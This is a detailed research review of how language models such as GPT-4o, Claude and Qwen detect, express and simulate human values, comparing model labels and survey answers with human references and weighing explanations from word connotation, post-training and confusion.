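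One of the published examples is a comment scolding someone for not calling the police about a stolen cat. The human annotators found no moral language in it, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. The care label is hard to dispute, since the comment shows concern for the cat. The authority label is less convincing, because Claude's reason was that the comment appeals to the police.

Reasons like that can also sway the people checking the labels. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025), nine people checked GPT-4o's moral labels for 150 tweets about vaccines. By majority vote, they accepted 92.7% of the labels when they could read the model's explanations and 71.7% when they couldn't. The explanations may have helped them see why a label was right, or may have led them to accept a wrong one. GPT-4o did base some labels on very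 little evidence. It labeled a tweet that only reported the Pentagon's vaccination requirement as an expression of authority, and explained that the aim was to protect the troops' health, which the tweet hadn't mentioned.

### The same model against a different reference

A month before the Bayesian paper, the same two researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, used the same Twitter and Reddit collections but counted a foundation as present if any annotator had marked it. Models now seemed to miss far too much. These are Claude Sonnet 4's results on Reddit:

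| Foundation | Missed, if one annotator's mark is enough | Missed, by the Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% |

Differences in the prompts may account for some of the gap, but the rule for combining labels matters a lot. Suppose three annotators each spot a foundation 47.3% of the time, the human average in the Bayesian paper, and err independently. Out of 100 texts that express the foundation, 85 will be marked by at least one annotator, but only 46 by at least two. A model that marks 80 seems to mark slightly too few under the "any annotator" rule and far too many under majority vote. But the "any annotator" rule also accepts a label that only one person gave by mistake. If each annotator wrongly marks 10.1% of the texts that lack the foundation, 27% of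 those texts will be wrongly marked by at least one of the three.

Under the "any annotator" rule, one annotator's label is enough to count a foundation as present, so over-assignment by the model is harder to explain by human omissions. Dividing Claude's recall by its precision gives the number of texts it labels with a foundation relative to the number the annotators label. For care, this ratio is 1.23 on both Twitter and Reddit. For all the extra labels to be right, every annotator would have had to miss care in the same texts. The other foundations are less consistent: loyalty has a ratio of 0.52 on Twitter and 1.31 on Reddit, which doesn't look like a fixed attitude to the word. Care is the foundation closest to benevolence, so its ratio is modest evidence that a model can over-assign an approved value.

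### How people can hide a model's skew

Human labels can also make a skewed model look fair. Suppose 100 texts express power by Schwartz's definition. Labellers who dislike the word "power" mark only 60 of them, and a model that has learned the same bias from human writing also marks 60. Its assignment ratio is 60/60 = 1, so it seems to have no skew, although it misses 40% of the power texts. A better model that marks 75 of them has a ratio of 1.25 and seems to over-assign power, so adjusting it to match the labellers would make it worse.

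Random disagreement does less harm. If labellers overlook 20 of the 100 power texts and mark 20 others by mistake, their total is still 100. A model that labels everything correctly still has a ratio of 1, even though its precision and recall both fall to 0.8. In a small sample the mistakes won't cancel exactly, but more texts or more labellers will make the ratio more precise.

Adding labellers doesn't correct a shared bias, because a thousand people who miss the value in the same 40 texts are as wrong as three. As the FDA guidance puts it, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." The Bayesian method doesn't correct a shared bias either, because it multiplies the labellers' probabilities as if their mistakes were independent. When all of them miss the value in a text, the method's result is that the value is absent.

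*Whose Values?* provides some evidence that labellers' own values affect what they see. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value helped to predict whether they would find it in a post, which the paper suggests is because people project their own values onto what they read. The eight include achievement and the two power values, dominance and resources. Since people in most countries rank power last among their own values, an ordinary group of labellers may see less of it than labellers who value power highly would. Self-direction and stimulation are also among the eight, so GPT-4's apparent lean towards openness on VKontakte could partly reflect the values of the experts it was compared with.

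In the same dataset, it can be hard to tell whether GPT-4o or the human raters are skewed. The researchers first had GPT-4o rate a large pool of posts to find ones with rarer values. Posts that GPT-4o rated at least 4 out of 6 for dominance got an average dominance rating of 0.47 from people, barely above the 0.37 they gave other posts. For caring, the corresponding averages were 2.55 and 1.24. GPT-4o may have found dominance where there was none, which would be the opposite of avoiding a disliked value, or people may have been reluctant to see it. GPT-4o and the people may also have been answering different questions, since the prompt told GPT-4o to include posts that oppose a value.

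Agreement among human raters doesn't settle whether the model is the one that is skewed. A typical rating of dominance was only 0.65 points from the other raters' average, compared with 1.62 for caring. But most of that agreement on dominance is on scores near zero, and a shared reluctance to see dominance would produce it too.

### Which references to trust

The best human references have many labellers per text. In *Whose Values?*, people agreed more with a group's average than with another individual, particularly once the group had more than three or four members. It also helps if the labellers differ, because they are then less likely to share biases. Republicans in that study were more likely than others to see hedonism, self-direction and humility in a post, so a sample drawn from one party would have produced different labels.

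Labellers should be able to consult the definitions as they work, which limits how much a value's name can influence them, and should preferably choose from a manageable list of values. *Leveraging LLMs for subjective value detection in argument statements* (Gorter, 2024) reports that when five computer science students chose freely among 54 values for 50 statements about energy policy, their agreement was barely above chance. This is a small bachelor's thesis, but the result is plausible because few people could keep 54 definitions in mind.

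Publishing every labeller's answer is also better than publishing a single verdict per text, because other researchers can then calculate the assignment ratio under several rules for combining the answers. If a model under-assigns power both by majority vote and when one labeller's mark is enough, the choice of rule can't have produced the skew. A bias shared by the labellers could still have produced it, and testing for that requires labellers who differ in how much they value power themselves.

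The best reference for inferring a person's values is usually that person's own answers to a values questionnaire. A stranger who labels the person's posts sees only what that person chose to write about. Asking people whether they recognise themselves in a model's profile is a weaker check, because a flattering profile is easy to accept. But questionnaires are biased too, because people tend to give answers that others would approve of (social desirability bias). Few like to admit that they want to be in charge, so a model that rates people as keener on power than they say they are could be closer to the truth than the questionnaire.

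## Do models lean the same way when they write or answer surveys?

A text limits the labels a model can sensibly give it. Writing tasks and survey questions leave the model more room, so a preference for approved values should be easier to see there. It is somewhat easier to see, but the most consistent preference has little to do with which values sound kind.

### Morals for the same stories

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people and models to write morals for the same stories. The stories were Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, machine-translated into the 14 countries' languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, 588 in all. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country, wrote another 392 between them.

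The same two models then used short definitions to mark which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. A moral could express several values or none. Each cell below gives the percentage of people's, GPT-4o's and Gemini's morals, in that order, that expressed the value.

| Value | Labelled by GPT-4o | Labelled by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3 / 44.9 / 24.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 / 70.4 |
| Self-direction | 16.2 / 42.9 / 33.2 | 42.0 / 64.8 / 61.7 |
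| Benevolence | 12.9 / 33.2 / 26.5 | 29.3 / 41.3 / 38.8 |
| Achievement | 3.6 / 2.0 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 17.3 / 17.3 |
| Tradition | 1.2 / 1.0 / 3.1 | 11.1 / 3.1 / 7.7 |
| Hedonism | 3.1 / 1.0 / 0.5 | 9.2 / 6.6 / 5.6 |
| Power | 2.7 / 1.5 / 1.0 | 7.3 / 2.0 / 3.1 |

Wu and Piper conclude that the models over-represent widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and under-represent power, achievement and hedonism. All four comparisons show under-representation of power and hedonism. Only one shows it for achievement (GPT-4o's morals as labelled by GPT-4o), and in the other three the models express achievement slightly more often than people do. The power figures are based on few cases. GPT-4o labelled about 16 of the people's morals and 5 of the models' as expressing power, while Gemini labelled about 43 and 10.

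The morals that models write for stories express more values, on average, than the morals people write. When GPT-4o labelled the morals, 35.9% of people's expressed none of the ten values, compared with 2.6% of the models'. When Gemini labelled them, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. People often wrote observations that recommend no particular goal, such as "Even an old hand can make a mistake" for a detective story. For the same story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals mentioned justice.

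Each value's ratio therefore needs to be divided by the overall rate, as with over-eager labelling. For example, GPT-4o's morals express 2.1 times as many values as people's do, according to GPT-4o's labels. After this correction, benevolence and self-direction are still over-represented in all four comparisons, by 13% to 40%. Power falls to between 0.23 and 0.36 of its expected share. Security no longer stands out, except in GPT-4o's labels of its own morals. Gemini labelled 65% of the people's morals as expressing security, so its security label doesn't distinguish writers very well.

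Gemini, the second labeller, found the same differences in benevolence and power as GPT-4o. This rules out the possibility that GPT-4o's morals scored highly only because GPT-4o recognised its own phrasing or applied an unusually strict standard to proverbs. The two labellers agreed on 85.3% of their yes-or-no decisions. Gemini assigned about 2.6 values per moral and GPT-4o about 1.1, a gap large enough to account for nearly all the disagreements. So Gemini mostly chose the same values as GPT-4o and added others.

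This check would not catch a bias that both labellers share. Both may detect a value more easily when a moral names it outright, as model-written morals tend to, than when a person only hints at it. "Trust your gut, you may be right" could count as self-direction, but a labeller that relies on words like "freedom" might miss it. No human labelled any of the morals, and Wu and Piper warn against treating the labels as ground truth.

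To exclude people who had used a chatbot, Wu and Piper discarded and replaced about 12% of the human submissions because they looked too much like the models' morals. Some of these were probably written without a chatbot, and removing them would exaggerate the difference between people and models, but not by much. Even if all the discarded morals were written without a chatbot and expressed benevolence as often as GPT-4o's do, the human figure would rise only from 12.9% to about 15% by GPT-4o's labels, still less than half of GPT-4o's 33.2%.

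### Answering as themselves

To find out what a model values, researchers often give it a questionnaire written for people. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, point out that models may have memorised these questionnaires, and that the questions are very different from what users ask. They started instead with 104 real requests for help or advice, sent to chatbots, Reddit and the newspaper column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each.

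The researchers had about 46 people per reply rate how similar it was to their own thoughts, rather than asking them which value it expressed. The same people also completed a standard 21-item values questionnaire. The researchers used a reply to measure power if people who scored higher on power also tended to rate the reply as more similar to their own thoughts, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

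This produces some surprising items, such as a reply that advises a lonely person to get back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. People who identified with it tended to score higher on achievement (a correlation of 0.49) and power (0.37), and lower on benevolence (−0.34), though many annotators would presumably label it as benevolence. Han and colleagues also tried 20 items from each of two older datasets. The existing label matched the values of the people who endorsed the item for only one item from one dataset and two from the other. This doesn't make the old labels wrong, because a labelling dataset and Value Portrait measure different things. A text can express benevolence without appealing especially to benevolent people.

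Some of the surprising items may also be flukes. The researchers checked 520 replies against ten values, for a total of 5,200 correlations. With 46 raters, about 4% of these, or roughly 220, would be above 0.3 or below -0.3 by chance alone, and the researchers found 549. The flukes should mostly blur the differences between values, but every model rated the same items, so agreement among models doesn't show that the items are sound.

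Han and colleagues gave the items to 44 models and asked how similar each reply was to the model's "own thoughts". A model's score for a value is its average rating on that value's items minus its average rating on all items. Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on tradition, power and achievement. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored +0.66 on benevolence, −0.30 on power and −0.42 on tradition. Hedonism was usually close to neutral. Tradition was the lowest value for 16 of the 27 models in the main results, and power was the lowest for only two.

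These scores rank a model's values against each other, not against people's, so they don't show a skew by themselves. A model that puts benevolence near the top and power near the bottom has much the same priorities as the people in Schwartz and Bardi's surveys. The scores can also change quickly. Mistral Small scored −0.22 on benevolence in its September 2024 version and +0.92 in its January 2025 version.

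Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 short scenes of someone misbehaving and asked them to rate how wrong the behaviour was, from 0 to 4. He compared their ratings with those from an earlier survey of Americans. On average, the models were harsher than the survey respondents on violations of care, fairness and liberty, such as a teenager chuckling at an amputee on the subway. They were milder on violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year.

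The gap was largest for loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value, though he didn't test this. Each company's larger and more capable models tended to be further from the human ratings. He calls the findings preliminary because they depend on one human sample and a fairly small set of scenes.

The harsher ratings for care fit the high benevolence scores in *Value Portrait*. The milder ratings for authority fit the low tradition scores, since a model that judges a girl mildly for taking the car after her curfew is giving little weight to conformity or tradition. These ratings aren't evidence of a dislike of power, because authority in this theory means respecting the people in charge, while power in Schwartz's theory means wanting to be one of them.

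A much larger comparison gives a different ranking. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Of the 22 models they list, 11 had stimulation as their top value, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none had benevolence.

This ranking is suspect because Zhang and colleagues used language models to map the survey questions onto Schwartz's values, and the mapping ranks power second for humanity as a whole. Power came last in Schwartz and Bardi's surveys, which measured the values directly. If the mapping misplaces power that badly for people, it may well misplace benevolence for models. Their other main finding depends less on how the dimensions are labelled. For about half of the models they examined closely, the answers varied less from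 one to the next than people in any single country vary from each other.

### Answering as other people

A model that answers for someone else must reflect how that person differs from others. Han and colleagues tested this by assigning GPT-4o an age, gender, politics or another characteristic, and then giving it the *Value Portrait* items. They compared the results with the values of 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. The table shows some of the gaps between groups.

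| Gap between groups | People | GPT-4o in role |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, left-wing minus right-wing | +0.03 | +0.74 |
| Tradition, left-wing minus right-wing | −0.29 | +0.10 |
| Tradition, men minus women | −0.11 | +0.58 |
| Hedonism, aged 80 and over minus 20–39 | −0.63 | −0.05 |
| Conformity, aged 80 and over minus 20–39 | +0.77 | +0.02 |

GPT-4o enormously exaggerates some differences between groups, as Han and colleagues emphasise, but it also misses some of the largest real ones. Its 80-year-olds are about as hedonistic as its 30-year-olds, and its left-wingers are slightly more traditional than its right-wingers. The people answered a questionnaire while GPT-4o rated replies to requests for advice, so the sizes of the differences are only roughly comparable, though their directions are safer to compare. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites earlier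 work in which GPT-3.5's simulated respondents overstated hostility between political and racial groups by a factor of about seven, which is some precedent for GPT-4o's political exaggeration.

All 25 roles lowered GPT-4o's benevolence score, by between 0.10 and 0.73. Apparently it doesn't portray everyone as being as benevolent as itself. Han and colleagues didn't include a role with no characteristics, so part of the drop may come from playing any role at all.

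The simulated people could still be kinder than real ones. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* tests this with 406 survey questions from the World Values Survey, two long-running American surveys (the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies), and an international replication of experiments on how people weigh gains and losses. A language model rewrote each question to stand alone and proposed one of six categories for it, and human reviewers removed the questions that didn't fit. The models then received the demographic profiles of real respondents and answered as those people.

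For each question, the researchers order the N possible answers from least to most benevolent. If F_i is the share of simulated people who choose answer i, and G_i is the share of real people who do, then

Benevolence Tendency Bias = Σ (i/N)(F_i − G_i)

where the sum runs over all N answers. A positive result means that the simulated people lean towards the more benevolent answers. Take a question with four answers:

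| Answer | Weight (i/N) | Real people | Simulated people | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least benevolent) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.0500 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.0375 |
| 4 (most benevolent) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.1000 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.0750 |

The bias is the difference between the two groups' average answer positions, divided by the number of answers. In this example, the average position rises from 2.7 to 3.0, so the bias is 0.3/4 = 0.075.

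The measure compares only averages, so it can miss large errors. If half of the real people choose the first of three answers and half choose the last, while every simulated person chooses the middle one, the bias is zero. The bias also depends on the number of possible answers, since moving everyone up by one answer adds 0.25 on a four-answer question but only 0.10 on a ten-answer one.

The average bias across models and categories is 0.027. On a four-answer question, that is about a tenth of the distance between one answer and the next. The bias is concentrated in harm aversion (0.066) and social desirability (0.059), which covers questions where people tend to give answers that make them look good. The bias for emotional softening is close to zero (0.001).

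These averages are supposed to cover 18 models, but the paper's results table lists 23, with no explanation for the difference. Averaging all 23 changes the results little. The overall average is 0.027, and the category averages are as follows.

| Category | Average bias, 23 models | Models with a positive bias |
|---|---|---|
| Harm aversion | 0.068 | 22 |
| Social desirability | 0.062 | 23 |
| Fairness optimism | 0.012 | 17 |
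| Prosociality | 0.011 | 17 |
| Benevolent interpretation | 0.005 | 14 |
| Emotional softening | 0.004 | 10 |

"Benevolence bias" is therefore a slightly misleading name. Prosociality is probably the category closest to benevolence in Schwartz's sense, but its average bias is small, and six of the 23 models lean the other way. The models mostly add respectability and caution. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* describes an earlier finding by Sun and colleagues that fits this well. Their simulated groups came close to real public opinion on many questions but did worst on socially sensitive ones, where they shifted towards socially desirable answers.

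Social desirability bias probably shifted the real respondents' answers in the same direction. If so, the figure for social desirability understates the gap between the simulated people and what real people privately think. None of the six categories is about power or hedonism, so the paper doesn't show whether simulated people want too little status or pleasure. The paper traces the lean mainly to post-training and reports that most of it can be removed without retraining the model.

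### Preferring a value and recognising it

The next table compares the results across tasks for the values with the most evidence. It leaves out the simulated survey respondents, because their six categories don't correspond to Schwartz's values.

| Value | Labelling texts | Writing morals | Answering as itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Too often | More than people | High |
| Tradition | Too rarely | Less than people in three of four comparisons | Usually lowest |
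| Benevolence | Too often in one Russian dataset, slightly too rarely in the other | More than people | High |
| Power | No sign of avoidance | Less than people | Low |
| Hedonism | Too rarely on VKontakte | Less than people | Near the middle |

Models lean towards self-direction and away from tradition in all three tasks. Kirgis's results are similar, in that the models gave more weight than people did to liberty and less to authority. Connotation doesn't obviously predict this lean, because "tradition" isn't a particularly negative word. The expected lean, towards benevolence and away from power, appears when models write and when they answer as themselves, but not reliably when they label.

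GPT-4o gives power a low score when it answers as itself and rarely writes a moral about it, so power is a useful test of whether a model's own preferences affect how it interprets other people's posts. In the *Whose Values?* data, GPT-4o found strong dominance in posts where people found almost none, and its predecessor GPT-4 assigned power too often on VKontakte. GPT-4o's own attitude to power, whatever it is, doesn't seem to stop it from using the label.

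Disliking a value could make a reader miss it or see it everywhere, or it could make no difference. Someone who can't stand bossy colleagues, for example, may be the first to notice that an email is bossy. So we can't predict from a model's preferences which direction a labelling error would take.

People don't consistently project their own preferences onto others either. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises a 1977 experiment by Ross and colleagues in which Stanford students chose between two courses of action and estimated how many of their peers would do the same. Students tended to think their own choice was the more common one. But in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 people took turns making choices and predicting someone else's, and their own preferences did not correlate significantly with those they attributed to others. Projection seems to depend on the task, and the same may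 be true of models.

A model's own values and the values it gives to others may change separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benevolence score in *Value Portrait* rose from 0.65 to 0.95 when its reasoning mode was switched on. In the benevolence-bias research, switching on reasoning made simulated people less benevolent, and so more realistic, in all three models tested. The two studies tested different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) also found that the values a model expresses vary between uses and subject areas, so it is risky to predict them in one task from another.

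Tradition is the value for which preference is most likely to affect labelling, since models both rate it low and assign it too rarely. But models may also miss it because Chetvergov's prompt included no definitions, and because Yeste and Rosso's models were given only one sentence without context. If preference were the cause, the models that rate tradition lowest should also miss it most often, but none of these researchers tested the same models on both rating and labelling.

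## Does the skew come from word connotations, from later training or from confusion?

A model that assigns benevolence too often might do so because "benevolence" is a flattering word, because its developers trained it to be kind, or because it can't tell benevolence from universalism. All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

If word connotations cause the skew, it starts in the pretraining text. "Power" often appears near words like "abuse" and "corrupt", and "benevolence" near words of praise. A base model has learned from little besides that text, so it should already have the skew. Renaming a value without changing its definition should also change how often the model assigns it.

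If post-training causes the skew, rewarding an assistant for kind and cautious answers would also change its answers on tasks where kindness is irrelevant. The tuned model should then be more skewed than its base model. Renaming the goal of being in charge might not help, because the model may have learned to avoid the goal itself.

If the skew comes from confusion, it doesn't depend on which values meet with approval. The model should mislabel values as similar ones, including less respectable ones, and clear definitions should help more than pleasanter names.

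Connotation and post-training both push labels towards approved values, so we can't use labelling errors alone to tell them apart. Doing so requires testing base models or renaming the values, and most of the relevant experiments do neither. Much of the evidence below therefore comes from tasks other than labelling.

### Approval in ordinary language

The connotation explanation assumes that text itself is skewed towards positive words, and older research shows that it is. For *Human Language Reveals a Universal Positivity Bias* (2015), Dodds and colleagues had people rate about 10,000 common words in each of ten languages from sad to happy. Happy words outnumbered sad ones in every language and across sources including books, tweets and song lyrics. A model trained on such text might favour approved labels simply because the text contains more approving words.

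Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases* (2017) that a program can learn approval from text without any instruction. They used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words close together if they occur in similar company. A word's connotation can then be measured as

association = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

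Flowers scored higher than insects, and musical instruments higher than weapons. The same calculation would give a score for "power" and "benevolence".

Neither paper is about chatbots, and word vectors are much cruder than today's models, since "power" has the same vector in "power station" and "power-hungry". More importantly, a model can learn that a word is unflattering without this affecting its labels, just as most people know that "greedy" is an insult and can still apply it accurately.

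### What ChatGPT wrote about each value

An early test on a chatbot found little skew. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long obsolete, the instruction "Elaborate on:" followed by one of 57 questionnaire items, or by the definition or name of one of the 19 values in the finer version of Schwartz's circle. They collected five replies to each prompt and counted the words in them using a dictionary that sorts 1,068 words by value. "Danger" counts towards security, for example, and "society" towards universalism.

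Words for universalism (1,385), self-direction (1,285) and benevolence (1,095) appeared most often in the replies to the questionnaire items, and words for tradition (322), hedonism (471) and stimulation (665) appeared least often. Fischer and colleagues saw no explicit value bias in this mix, though they thought there might be a slight lean towards universalism.

Even the slight lean may come from the questionnaire's design, which splits universalism into three narrower values, and self-direction and benevolence into two each, but doesn't split tradition, hedonism or stimulation. Three times as many prompts were therefore about universalism as about tradition. Dividing each count by the number of narrower values brings universalism down to 462, slightly below hedonism and well below stimulation. This adjustment is crude, because a reply about one value also contains words for others, but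 it leaves little reason to think that GPT-3.5 favoured universalism.

The researchers also tried to predict the ten counts from how common each value's dictionary words are on the English-language web and how important people in nine countries said the value was to them. The table gives the standardised effects, which show how many standard deviations the count rises when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

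| Prompt | Word frequency | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire items | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Definitions | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Names alone | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Only the 0.63 is statistically significant, and with ten data points its confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.19. Fischer and colleagues emphasise the ratings, which suggest that GPT-3.5 wrote more about the values people care about. When the prompt gave only the values' names, word frequency seems to matter more, as we would expect if the model used familiar words when it had little to go on. But frequent words don't necessarily express approval. Words for power came third in the replies to bare names, no doubt partly because the replies repeated "power" from the prompt.

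The replies also give some support to confusion as an explanation, since mix-ups became more common as the prompts gave less detail about the value. When prompts used full questionnaire items, the reply always had more dictionary words for the value in the prompt than for any other value. There was one exception among the 19 values when prompts used definitions, and there were three when they used bare names. Replies about "stimulation" had more words for self-direction, and replies about the part of universalism that concerns equality and justice had more words for benevolence. Both pairs are neighbours in Schwartz's circle. The third mix-up, between avoiding upsetting people and universalism, is harder to explain that way.

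### What is common and what is ideal

According to a more ambitious theory, the examples a model gives fall somewhere between what is common and what is ideal. Psychologists had already proposed this for people. When asked how many hours of television a person watches in a day, people tend to think of a number between their estimate of the average and the amount they consider ideal.

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, tested the idea on GPT-4 with 40 concepts, such as hours of exercise in a week and minutes late for an appointment. In separate conversations, they asked for the average, for the ideal, and for the first number that came to mind, ten times each. The drift towards the ideal is

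drift = (average − first number) / (average − ideal)

so 0 means that the first number equals the average, and 1 means that it equals the ideal. For sugary drinks in a week, GPT-4 gave an average of 6.53, an ideal of 0 and a first number of 5.7. The drift is 0.83/6.53, or 0.13. People in an earlier experiment gave 9.17, 2.41 and 5.91 for the same question, which is a drift of 0.48.

GPT-4 gave consistent answers for 36 of the concepts, and for 24 of them the first number was on the ideal side of the average. That would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

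This result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4's first number was usually about 3, whatever the question. It gave 3.7 for the calories a person consumes in a day and 3.35 for the percentage of students who cheat on an exam. Most of the concepts are things people would like less of, and their averages are mostly above 3, so a small number nearly always falls on the ideal side of the average. A program that always answered "3" would have landed on the ideal side for 26 of the 36 concepts, more than GPT-4 did. The pattern could come entirely from a default answer prior, which is the answer a model tends to give regardless of the details of the case.

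A second experiment avoids most of this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and showed GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 imaginary people, which averaged about 45. One version of the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave high grades to people who did a lot of it. Another described it as harmful and reversed the grades. GPT-4 was roughly right in both versions when asked for the average, but when asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave 46.7 on average for the healthy hobby and 36.5 for the harmful one. Without grades, or with random grades, its numbers didn't shift significantly.

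GPT-4 evidently identified the average, but its output still shifted towards what the prompt described as good. "Glubbing" means nothing, so the word itself can't have caused the shift. This shows that approval can shift a model's output away from information in its prompt, but the approval here was explicit, whereas a value's name only suggests it.

The researchers later extended the work to 500 concepts and 15 models in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025). According to their online summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the pull towards the ideal was stronger in larger models and in models with post-training. This suggests that post-training strengthens the pull, but the researchers say that they can separate its possible sources "only coarsely". Testing more concepts also does not rule out the possibility that a model favours a particular small number.

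A model's ideals can differ from people's too. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal for 19 of the 36 concepts, while people did so for one. For the percentage of high-school students who drink, people's ideal was 13.71 and GPT-4's was zero. One would expect zero from a product that a company has trained to be respectable, but the experiment had no base model for comparison, so it can't show whether that training caused the answer.

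### When moral approval affects other judgments

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) provides the best evidence that approval spreads from one kind of value to another inside a model. It tests whether models keep moral goodness separate from good grammar and high prices. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and three more versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. For ratings by Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, the correlation was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to an error-free sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water.

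Rarity doesn't seem to explain why immoral sentences get low grammar ratings, though they may be unusual to a model, as ungrammatical ones are. The correlation was still 0.40 when the researchers used versions that were about equally predictable to the model at every level of grammar.

The price test added an object to each scene, such as a watch worth $25, $450 or $7,500 on the wrist of a nurse at a kidney donation. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action, and much less with the price of the object. This result is harder to interpret than that of the grammar test, because the models had to rate the whole sentence, and a sentence about a donated kidney arguably does describe something valuable, whatever the price of the watch. In both tests, morality influenced the other ratings, but neither grammar nor price had much effect on the moral ratings.

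Cho and colleagues then changed the models' internal activity while they answered. They averaged the activity for 48 sentences about good deeds, subtracted the average for 48 sentences about bad ones, and treated the difference as the direction in which the model represents morality. If x is the activity at some point in the model and d is that direction, with length 1, then the usual way to remove morality is

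x − (x · d)d

Subtracting the moral part once didn't give reliable results, so the researchers subtracted twice as much, which reverses it instead of deleting it. The correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and real prices then rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and its grammar ratings improved too. Two other models gave similar results. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings still correlated at 0.68 with people's, down from 0.92, so the intervention was far from a clean removal of morality. Still, the improvement suggests that moral information had been interfering with the other judgments.

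Cho and colleagues also compared three base models with their tuned versions and found the overlap in both. They suspect it comes from ordinary language, in which people use "good" for deeds, sentences and watches alike. This largely fits the connotation explanation, because approval learned from text affects unrelated judgments even before post-training.

Moral approval might make models use the label "power" too often for texts about bad deeds and too rarely for texts about good ones, rather than avoid it overall. Similarly, an unpleasant tone may have caused some security texts to be labelled "power" in the Russian test. The explanation may also apply to fewer and fewer models. The large commercial systems that Cho and colleagues tested distinguished the kinds of goodness in their answers, and even in the small GPT-5.4 nano, morality affected only the price ratings.

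### Base models and the assistants made from them

The most direct evidence that the skew comes from post-training involves simulated survey respondents. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* compared Qwen2.5 base models with their tuned versions at five sizes, using the same measure of how far simulated answers lean towards the benevolent end. Tuning raised the average bias at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, most at 32 billion, and lowered it slightly at 3 billion.

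In the newer Qwen3 family, the average bias also rose with model size, from near zero in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 0.045 in the one with 32 billion. Social desirability and optimism about fairness grew fastest, while harm aversion went from slightly below the human level to above it. The 235-billion model averages less, at 0.038, although it uses only about 22 billion of its parameters at a time. Across different companies' models, the more capable ones had slightly less bias, so the trend within Qwen doesn't hold generally.

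The paper concludes that the bias comes mainly from post-training. That is probably right, but the comparison could exaggerate the effect, because it shows how much the bias changed, not how biased the base models were. A small base model may not understand the task and choose answers almost at random. In the earlier example of a question with four answers, people average 2.7 and random answers average 2.5, which gives a bias of −0.05. If tuning only taught the model to answer the way people do, its bias would rise by 0.05 to zero, and the model would be no kinder than people are. Learning the task could also explain why bias begins to rise with size among the Qwen3 models, but not why the larger ones go past the human level.

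Post-training could even push them past it without teaching kindness. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces another problem to this stage of training. A tuned model may be able to describe the spread of a population's answers, yet fail to reproduce it when answering one person at a time. In the same four-answer example, a model that gives everyone the most common answer, the third, has an average of 3.0 and a bias of 0.075. Most people give fairly decent answers to survey questions, so a model that exaggerates the majority's answers looks much like a benevolent one.

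Researchers could separate the two explanations with questions whose most common answer is less benevolent than the average answer. On those questions, a model that has learned to give kind answers should still be more benevolent than average, while one that only exaggerates the majority view should be less so.

One result does suggest that the skew is more than exaggeration. The benevolence-bias researchers rewrote the simulated people as selfish, antisocial and tolerant of harm, and tested three tuned models in these roles. The models became less optimistic about fairness and less inclined to interpret others kindly. But on harm aversion, prosociality and social desirability, they never scored below ordinary people, even though the prompt described much worse people. The paper attributes this to safety training, which concentrates on those qualities. That is a reasonable guess, but no base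 model was given the same test, and a base model might also fail to stay in such a role for 406 survey questions.

### Training a model towards one value

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained copies of eight open-weight models from three families, some base and some tuned, each copy towards one of 15 values. These values are traits such as empathy, honesty, curiosity, deception and violence, rather than Schwartz's ten. The training data came from preference datasets, in which each prompt has two responses and a person or a model has marked the better one. For each value, the researchers kept the pairs in which only one response expressed it and trained the model to prefer that response.

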